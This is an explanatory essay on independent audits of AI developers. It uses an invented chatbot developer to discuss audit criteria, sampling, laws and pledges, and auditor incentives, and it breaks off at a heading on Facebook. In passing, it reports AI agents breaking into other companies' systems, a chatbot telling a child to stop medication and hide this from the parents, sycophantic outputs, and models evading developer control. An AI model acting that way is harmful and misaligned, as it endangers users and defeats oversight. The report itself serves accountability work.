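# Independent audits of AI developers for accuracy, bias, harmful outputs and privacy

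## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party with no stake in the result examines whether the developer's models and practices meet stated criteria. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own public promises. The auditor sees material that the public does not, such as training records and internal test results, and reaches a reasoned conclusion that other people can rely on. An audit can cover many things, including the accuracy of a model's answers, bias against groups of people, harmful outputs and privacy, all of which matter to ordinary users.

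Consider an invented developer, Larkfield. It trains a model and offers it as a chatbot. Members of the public ask the chatbot health questions, and employers use it to rank job applicants. Larkfield has made four promises:

- At most 5% of the chatbot's answers to health questions are wrong.
- When the chatbot ranks job applicants, the selection ratio between groups is at least 0.8. The ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. If 20% of men and 15% of women make the shortlist, it is 0.75, and Larkfield has broken its promise.
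- The chatbot gives harmful answers to under 0.1% of a defined class of requests, or fewer than one in a thousand.
- Larkfield does not train on the chats of users who opted out.

An auditor can estimate accuracy, bias and the rate of harmful outputs by sampling. The opt-out promise allows no exceptions, and nobody can verify that the developer has kept it just by talking to the chatbot.

### The parts of an audit

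ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively to find out how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the definition in full.

The subject of an audit is whatever the auditor examines. According to *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), it can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a mixture of these. For Larkfield it is a mixture, because some of the promises are about the chatbot and one is about how the company handles data.

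Auditors judge a developer against criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers audits against laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies, separately or together. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), is stricter and lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the characteristics of suitable criteria. "Our chatbot is safe" would not be suitable, because two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions. "At most 5% of the chatbot's answers to health questions are wrong" comes much closer, though someone still has to decide which health questions count and what makes an answer wrong.

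A developer's own promises can also be too easy to keep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, gives the example of a company whose only claim is that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Confirming that claim would be of little use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also to evaluate the company against standards it did not write.

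An auditor needs enough evidence, and it has to be of good enough quality. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for audit-like work outside financial statements, calls these requirements "sufficiency" and "appropriateness". For example, ten thousand graded answers from last year's Larkfield model would be a lot of evidence, but they would be a poor guide to how this year's model behaves.

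The examiner has to come from outside the company. ISO distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation runs on itself, from second-party audits, which customers or other interested parties run, and third-party audits. An employer that checks Larkfield's ranking tool before buying it is a second party with its own interests. Independence also comes in degrees. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, considers whether the company controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published. An outside firm that lets Larkfield decide all three is not independent in practice.

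An audit ends with a conclusion, which must be useful to someone other than the company. ICAEW describes a three-party relationship between the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users of the report. How confident those users can be in the conclusion depends on the assurance level, which varies with access and methods. Even a damning conclusion changes nothing by itself. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that regulators, courts or citizens' groups must understand and use the information that audits produce.

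### What else goes by the name

People use the word "audit" loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" in a law may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous independent review with access to the data.

Many academics use "audit" in another sense, to mean testing from the outside without the company's cooperation. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of a recent book on AI auditing, describes the practice this way in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Such testing can find a lot. Metaxa's group needed no inside access to collect thousands of chatbot answers about abortion and compare them with the law in each US state. On average about 78% were accurate, but the figure was 44% in North Dakota and 99% in Vermont. The group would have needed inside access to learn which chats a developer had trained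 on. Metaxa hopes regulators will one day require companies to hand over internal data, as they must in a financial audit.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define "audit" differently. They limit the term to checks on what a system does, mostly after launch, and use "assurance" for a broader examination that also covers the processes behind the system and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers call this broader examination an audit too. The broader sense fits a developer better, because a promise like Larkfield's on opted-out chats is about a process.

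Several other exercises supply evidence for an audit but are not audits themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually marked automatically. Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 health questions and finds 40 wrong answers, an error rate of 4%. An auditor would still want to know who chose the questions, whether they were in the model's training data, and whether the public gets the same version that Larkfield tested.

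In red-teaming, people or automated agents try to provoke a system into harmful or forbidden behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this adversarial approach with the fixed inputs of a benchmark and notes that red-teaming does not represent a population. Red-teaming is therefore good for showing that a failure can happen, but much weaker for estimating how often it does. Bogen explains that a search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like, while a check on particular safeguards may work best with specialists and a set protocol. Only an exercise with fixed definitions and a fixed protocol could provide evidence about Larkfield's promise of under 0.1%.

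An impact assessment sets out whom a system might hurt and how. An organisation usually writes one about its own system. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, classes impact assessments as self-assessments, which often give independent evaluators a starting point.

Certification means passing an assessment against a predefined standard, with institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An audit can be the basis for a certificate, but Mökander and colleagues stress that the two are not the same, and an audit can end without one. A certificate for Larkfield's management system would attest to the company's procedures for handling AI risks, not to the chatbot's accuracy, and the chatbot could still get 8% of health questions wrong.

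A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Some cards include findings from outside testers, but the developer writes the card and decides what goes into it, so an auditor should treat its contents as claims to check.

### How a developer makes a model

To create the training data, the developer first gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and possibly some from its own users' chats, and filters out what it does not want.

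In pre-training, software runs the model over this text and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each round of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. The result is a general text predictor that has absorbed a good deal of medicine, along with the mistakes and prejudices in the text. Mökander and colleagues point out that such statistical methods are poor at distinguishing correct statements from merely plausible ones, which is roughly why Larkfield's health promise needs checking.

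Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples, and often on people's ratings of its answers. The developer uses the ratings to estimate what people prefer, then adjusts the model to score well on that estimate. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific review, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training.

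At release, the developer builds the model into a product with standing instructions, filters and logs. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. A released model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes them, so a user's chat affects them only if the developer uses it in later training. But developers often change weights, filters and instructions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

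An organisation that uses a model in its own product or decisions is a deployer. An employer that ranks applicants with Larkfield's model chooses the job description, the instructions to the model, the cut-off for the shortlist and whether a person reviews the result. It does not choose the training data and cannot find out whether the data includes an opted-out chat. Larkfield controls the data, the weights and the post-training, and it can replace the model while the employer is still using it. Brundage and colleagues also count a company as a developer if it significantly extends the abilities of someone else's model, for instance by training it further. They argue that an audit of a company building on a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

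### Governance, model and application

Mökander and colleagues turn this division of labour into a scheme with three layers, each with its own audit.

A governance audit examines the organisation. The auditor checks whether its procedures and quality management are adequate, compiles records of how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires deeper access than the other two types of audit, including access to premises, documents, staff and training data. Checking Larkfield's opt-out promise is mostly a task for a governance audit, because the auditor has to trace a user's choice from the settings page to the training set.

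A model audit tests the model before anyone builds it into a particular product. The authors suggest testing performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected inputs), information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness, and reviewing the training data. The auditor needs direct access to the model but does not need to see how the company runs. The authors place this audit after pre-training and before adaptation. That timing is now out of date, because an auditor who tested only the pre-trained model would learn little about what the finished assistant refuses.

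An application audit examines a product built on the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and within the model's intended uses, then assess how its outputs affect people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs alone, is often enough.

Doing one of these audits does not cover the rest. To test the health promise, a model auditor might use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, including healthcare, but Mökander and colleagues caution that even a strong score does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. The hiring promise is even harder to test on the model alone. The selection ratio cannot be calculated without applicants, a job and a cut-off, and what counts as unjust discrimination differs between settings and jurisdictions.

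A month of good shortlists at one employer would not show whether Larkfield respects opt-outs, or whether it would notice if its next update made the rankings worse. A company with excellent procedures can also ship a model that is wrong too often. The authors therefore want each audit to inform the others. The application auditor uses the limits found in the model audit to decide where to look, the company uses records from applications in its next redesign, and the governance auditor checks that the company has a way to take in such feedback.

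They offer this as a blueprint and admit that the audits overlap. For example, both the governance audit and the model audit could reasonably examine training data.

### Why outsiders, and why some object

Developers already test their own models, and they know them better than anyone else does. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on these tests alone. A developer may not foresee every way its system can cause harm, and the race to release puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Publishing more would only partly help, because much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for good reason, and outsiders who see only a summary cannot tell whether the company has softened or withheld bad results. An auditor can read the confidential material and report on it without releasing it.

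There is some evidence that outside testing works. The same authors report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. This shows that outsiders can find problems, but not that audits make developers safer overall. Several of the authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in whether outside testing is seen to work.

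NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records objections from the agency's public consultation that the field was too immature for mandatory audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, considered it premature to require independent audits. HRPA, an association of human resources executives, argued that there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias in hiring systems. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, said third-party audits were an immature way to detect or reduce harmful bias. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small firm, though another commenter thought audit costs were modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

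Most of these objectors represented companies that might have had to pay for audits. NTIA agreed with them that internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time, but judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient. It also thought the costs were manageable, for example through shared audit standards and tools that let an auditor ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. Lawmakers have since begun to require some audits despite the objections.

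HRPA's point about standards is its most lasting one, because an audit without agreed criteria is little more than an opinion. Agreed criteria matter more for some of a developer's promises than for others. Reasonable people disagree about what makes an answer harmful or a shortlist fair, but whether Larkfield trained on an opted-out user's chats is a question of fact, and the difficulty is getting access to the records.

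## Deciding what the audit covers and what counts as passing

An audit's scope is what the auditor examines, and its criteria define what counts as passing. If either is badly chosen, careful testing will not make up for it. Governments have begun to set the scope of some audits, and most have focused on a few very severe dangers. Wrong health answers, biased shortlists of candidates and misuse of users' chats mostly fall outside that scope.

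### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large enough to be covered after that date has 90 days to comply.

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a frontier model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later training counts towards the total, so if Larkfield used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for post-training, its model would exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. But if Larkfield's revenue was only $300 million, it would not have to be audited, however many people relied on its health answers.

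The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the Act. Under that section, the developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including details such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

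The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot gives bad advice about a common medicine, and over a year 60 people in different towns become seriously ill. It would be hard to call this a single incident, and giving bad advice is not one of the three things, so the auditor would have no duty to look into it.

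The audit is fairly demanding within this scope. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority to do their job. The auditor must disclose the methods used, the kind of information reviewed, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

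Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows the redactions, so the developer has some influence over what the regulators learn.

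A federal law could eventually take over much of this, and one candidate, the FRONTIER Act, is a bill in Congress. Illinois would let a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state Act only if the federal law required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override state law, even with a weaker audit requirement.

### Pledges, a code and a letter

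The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is nominally broader than the Illinois Act but much vaguer. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

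The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

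Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards, which will be the companies' own. "Working as intended" is also a vague test. An auditor could check whether Larkfield's chatbot is right 95% of the time, if that is what its designers intended. But if they only intended it to be helpful and pleasant, it might pass even if it gets doses wrong.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has looked for suitable evaluators in good time and found none.

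These evaluators test a model for "systemic" risks, which is a narrower task than auditing the company. The code requires developers to always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Mass discrimination could therefore be covered, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk.

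The closest thing to an official request for an audit of everyday harms is a December 2025 letter from a group of US Attorneys General (2025) to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic outputs flatter users or reinforce their beliefs and emotions to win approval. The letter's definition of delusional outputs includes anything false or likely to mislead the user, so it covers inaccuracy as well as chatbots that claim to be human. The attorneys general wanted the companies to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted outsiders to be able to test systems before release and publish the findings without the company's approval.

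The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that the coalition gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. The coalition's letter does not legally require them to hire an auditor, but it carries some weight because the attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and warned that inadequate safeguards might violate it.

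The table compares what each instrument asks outside auditors or evaluators to examine.

| Instrument | Status | Accuracy | Bias | Harmful outputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law, with audits from 2028 | No | No | Only where they bear on catastrophic risk | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not named; depends on what designers intended | Not named; depends on what designers intended | Not named; depends on what designers intended | Not named |
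| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with EU law | Only if the developer finds a systemic risk | Only if the developer finds a systemic risk | Weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation | Only if the developer finds a systemic risk |
| Attorneys General' letter | Request | Yes | No; asks for public reporting instead | Yes | No |

The four instruments cover privacy least well. The Illinois Act requires the developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights, but that protects the company's property, not its users' chats. The attorneys general list children's privacy laws among those that companies may be breaking, but they don't ask for auditors to examine children's privacy. None of the four instruments would clearly require anyone to check Larkfield's opt-out promise.

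A developer can therefore pass every audit that these instruments require and still break all four of Larkfield's promises. Other laws may apply to those promises, but a catastrophic-risk audit still does not check health answers. Anyone who reads that a developer "passed its independent audit" should first find out what the audit covered.

### How broad should an audit be?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or AI facilitating self-harm. Larkfield's wrong health answers would count as unintended behaviour, and a theft of its users' chats as an information security failure.

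Even this list does not name bias, although a skewed ranking could perhaps count as unintended behaviour. The opt-out promise also has no clear place in the list, since a developer that trains on chats it already holds has not had anything stolen.

The same paper argues that auditors should look at the whole company, because risk comes from the way software, hardware and management interact. Suppose an auditor tests Larkfield's model through the interface that programmers use and finds hardly any harmful answers. The public chatbot might have a different filter, or a product manager might be able to turn the filter off when it slows things down. The auditor could then draw the wrong conclusion about the chatbot from an accurate test of the programmers' interface.

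The main argument for broad audits is that narrow ones can miss what hurts people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. This is only one law, and it concerns hiring tools rather than developers as a whole, but it shows that a legal duty to audit can achieve little.

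The attorneys general's letter lists deaths of individual users, hospitalisations for psychosis and poisonings, as well as a chatbot that told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed medication and how to hide this from the parents. The list comes from news reports, lawsuits and advocacy groups, so it cannot show how common such cases are, or that the chatbot caused each one. But a health chatbot could plausibly cause such harms, and because they happen to one or two people at a time, an audit with a threshold of 50 casualties is not designed to find them.

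Cost, the most familiar objection to a broad audit, is a weak objection for the biggest companies. If auditing each of the four areas cost $500,000, the $2 million total would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but 40% for one with revenue of $5 million. That is a good reason to exempt small firms or ask less of them. A shortage of competent auditors may be harder to fix than a shortage of money. A broad audit needs clinicians, statisticians, employment specialists and security engineers, and Brundage and colleagues count expanding the supply of auditors without lowering their quality among the most urgent problems.

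Shallow checking is a separate and more serious objection to a broad audit. An auditor with a fixed budget who takes on more topics learns less about each. Say Larkfield's auditor can afford to have experts grade 1,000 answers. If all of them are health answers and the true error rate is about 5%, the estimate will usually land within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. If other topics take up most of the budget and only 250 are health answers, the margin grows to 2.7 points, and the auditor can no longer tell a good chatbot from a rather bad one. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

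They answer that individual audits may specialise as long as the audits together cover everything. That seems right if each report also lists what it left out. Larkfield could have its health answers and opt-outs examined closely this year and its hiring tool next year, provided that employers do not read this year's report as approval of the hiring tool.

Another objection is that many harms depend on how people use a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. Among Larkfield's promises, this matters most for hiring, where the employer picks the job description and the cut-off. It matters less for health answers, because Larkfield runs the chatbot itself and can see what people ask. It hardly matters for opt-outs, because later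 use of the model doesn't change whether a chat entered the training data. Even for hiring, an auditor can test the tool on stated kinds of job and cut-offs, and limit the conclusion to those.

A better defence of the narrow laws is that catastrophes are irreversible and few other institutions check for them, whereas discrimination and privacy already have laws and regulators. If competent auditors are scarce, perhaps they should work where few others are checking. But the existing discrimination and privacy laws often depend on someone noticing a harm and complaining. A rejected applicant cannot see how Larkfield's model ranked everyone else, and a user cannot look through the training data, so an auditor's access helps most in these cases.

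For a developer like Larkfield, whose products affect people's health and jobs, all four areas belong in the audit programme. The depth and timing of the tests can vary. A developer whose model never ranks job applicants would not need a hiring test.

### Turning a promise into a criterion

To check an aim such as "the chatbot should be accurate", an auditor needs to settle five things. The population is the set of cases the aim covers. The measure is what the auditor counts or calculates, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. The evidence is the material the auditor will use. The tolerance is how much error or doubt the auditor will accept before refusing to give a pass.

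Here is one way to do this for Larkfield. The thresholds come from its promises, and an auditor would have to choose and defend the other details.

| Promise | Population | Measure | Threshold | Evidence | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers | Answers to the public's health questions from the current chatbot over three months | Share with at least one error, judged against named clinical guidelines | At most 5% | Random sample of 2,000, each graded by two clinicians | The whole 95% confidence interval must be at or below 5% |
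| Job rankings | Applicants in each of ten job categories, with the top 20% shortlisted | Lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's | At least 0.8 in every category | Rankings of real past applications, with applicants' recorded sex and ethnicity | No pass for a category with too few applicants to tell |
| Harmful answers | Real requests in listed categories, such as help with self-harm | Share of answers that encourage the harm or give usable help | Under 0.1% | Random sample of at least 3,000, graded by a written rule | 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1% |
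| Opted-out chats | All chats of users who opted out before a training run began | Number of those chats in the training data | Zero | Complete comparison of chat records with training data | None |

The choice of population can decide the result. Suppose 80% of health questions are simple and the chatbot gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 20% are about doses of medicine and it gets 14% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 4.4%, so Larkfield passes, even though the error rate for questions about doses is nearly three times the promised maximum. The auditor might therefore set a separate threshold for these questions, or at least report the error rate for them separately.

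Averages can hide the same sort of problem in hiring. Suppose two job categories each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. In the first, 20% of the men and 14% of the women make the shortlist, a ratio of 0.7. In the second, 20% of both groups do, a ratio of 1. Across both categories, the rates are 20% and 17%, so the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes, even though its ratio in the first category falls short of what was promised. That is why the table includes the words "in every category".

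The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A count of wrong answers, for example, gives a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin the same weight as a wrong dose of it. Larkfield did not distinguish between such errors in its promise, so the auditor has to test the promise as written but could add a second measure for dangerous errors.

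Tolerance is the part people most often forget. A sample gives an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with it at that level of confidence. If 40 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rate is 4%, but the interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%, so Larkfield might be keeping its promise or breaking it. If 80 out of 2,000 are wrong, the rate is still 4%, but the interval ends just below 5%. Under the rule in the table, only the larger sample passes. It seems fair that an unclear result should not count as a pass, since Larkfield made the promise and users are harmed if it is broken.

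Rare events need bigger samples. Even if the auditor finds no harmful answers, they have to check about 3,000 answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is under one in a thousand. The sample also has to match the kind of requests the audit is assessing. Red-teaming results can't show how often ordinary requests produce harmful answers, and a low rate among ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to attempts to trick it.

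Sampling is nearly useless for checking the opt-out promise. If 50 opted-out chats are hidden among 10 million in the training data, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of including even one, so the auditor has to compare the full records. The promise's wording also needs care. If a user opts out in June, the promise, read literally, covers their chats from May too, because it refers to the chats of users who opted out and not to chats after the opt-out. But if Larkfield had already trained a model on the May chats before the user opted out, the criterion in the table would not count that as a breach, which might surprise some users.

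The auditor should set the audit's scope and pass criteria in writing before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could too easily choose a cut-off that brings the hiring ratio to 0.8, or decide afterwards that the awkward questions were not about health. If the auditor has to change a criterion midway, the report should give the old version, the new one and the reason.

### Who sets the bar

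Precise criteria do not help much if the developer can make them easy to meet. Suppose Larkfield promises an error rate of at most 5% and its true rate is 6%. A rival promises at most 15% and gets 12% wrong. An auditor who only checks promises will fail Larkfield and pass the rival, whose chatbot makes twice as many mistakes. Larkfield could then pass next year by promising 10%.

The Illinois Act is partly open to this problem. A developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it sets them itself, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a lenient framework. The Act makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also describe how they take national and international standards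 into account, but that requirement alone does not hold them to a minimum standard.

Brundage and colleagues propose judging companies against outside standards as well as their own promises, which removes the reward for making weak ones. They would also let auditors define measures and criteria themselves. But if each auditor sets its own criteria, results from different auditors are not comparable, and developers have a reason to hire the least demanding one. A legislature, regulator or standards body is better placed to set a common minimum. Where there is no such minimum, the auditor can compare the chatbot with something users would otherwise rely on, such as a nurse-run telephone line, and explain the choice.

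Publishing the measured result also helps and needs no new law. "Larkfield: 6%, against a promise of 5%" and "Rival: 12%, against a promise of 15%" would show readers which chatbot is more accurate, as long as both auditors used the same population and measure.

A promise can set a strict threshold and still protect few users. Larkfield's promise on opted-out chats allows no exceptions, but it doesn't protect users who never found the setting. If Larkfield put the opt-out five menus deep and only 1% of users chose it, the company could keep its promise while training on nearly everyone's health questions. An auditor who checked only the promise would find no failure, and would need an outside criterion, such as a legal rule on consent, to judge whether users had a real choice.

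## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Even with clear criteria and a good sample, an auditor must be willing to report a failing result. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an audit firm charges Larkfield $500,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for another four years. The clinicians grading Larkfield's health answers find 84 errors in a sample of 2,000. The error rate is 4.2%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is slightly above 5%, so Larkfield does not pass. Larkfield would pass if the auditor reclassified four borderline answers as correct. The auditor could do this without telling an outright lie, and would then have a better chance of earning another $2 million.

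*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other industries and finds strong evidence that letting the audited party choose and pay the auditor makes audits worse. For instance, car owners who can choose their vehicle inspector tend to choose a lenient one. The paper also describes an audit that HireVue commissioned of the software it sells for assessing job applicants. HireVue controlled the scope, and the auditor reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

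### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

The rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. For that lower fee, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

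The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning the plant.
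- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. To compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups, the researchers also sent the same engineers to some of those plants near the end of the second year.

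Under the old system, audit reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

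The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of smoke readings as just inside the limit, while 14% of repeat measurements fell in that range.

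The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. The size of the average fall is somewhat uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

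They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Paying for accuracy may have mattered, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

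### How much carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict of interest, though they caution that their results may not apply in other sectors. AI auditing differs from pollution auditing in Gujarat in several ways that matter, starting with the number of clients. An audit firm with 40 equal clients loses 2.5% of its revenue if one leaves, while a firm with four loses 25%. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

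Having few auditors could help in one respect, since a large, well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. But recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Suppose only four firms can audit Larkfield, but one helped build its safety filters and another advises its main rival. That leaves two firms in the lottery, and Larkfield will soon know both well.

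Auditors also need longer to learn how an AI developer works. An auditor in Gujarat spent about a day at the plant on each visit, but someone checking Larkfield's opt-out promise might need weeks to understand how chats move through the company's systems before testing anything. Changing auditors every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work, and three years seems sensible for a developer.

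Setting a fixed fee would also be hard. The researchers could work out a fair price from the regulator's list of charges for sampling, but AI audits have no such list. Auditors will skimp on the work if the fee is too low, and developers will reasonably complain if it is too high.

The repeat checks used in Gujarat should carry over best to AI audits. A second team could regrade a random 400 of the 2,000 health answers without seeing the first team's grades, and rerun the search for opted-out chats on a random batch of records. The second team would have to test a saved copy of the same chatbot. The typical repeat check in Gujarat came 10 days after the audit, and Larkfield might update its model in that time. If the results then differed, nobody could tell whether the first auditor had been careless or the chatbot had changed.

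### Facebook's privacy assessments

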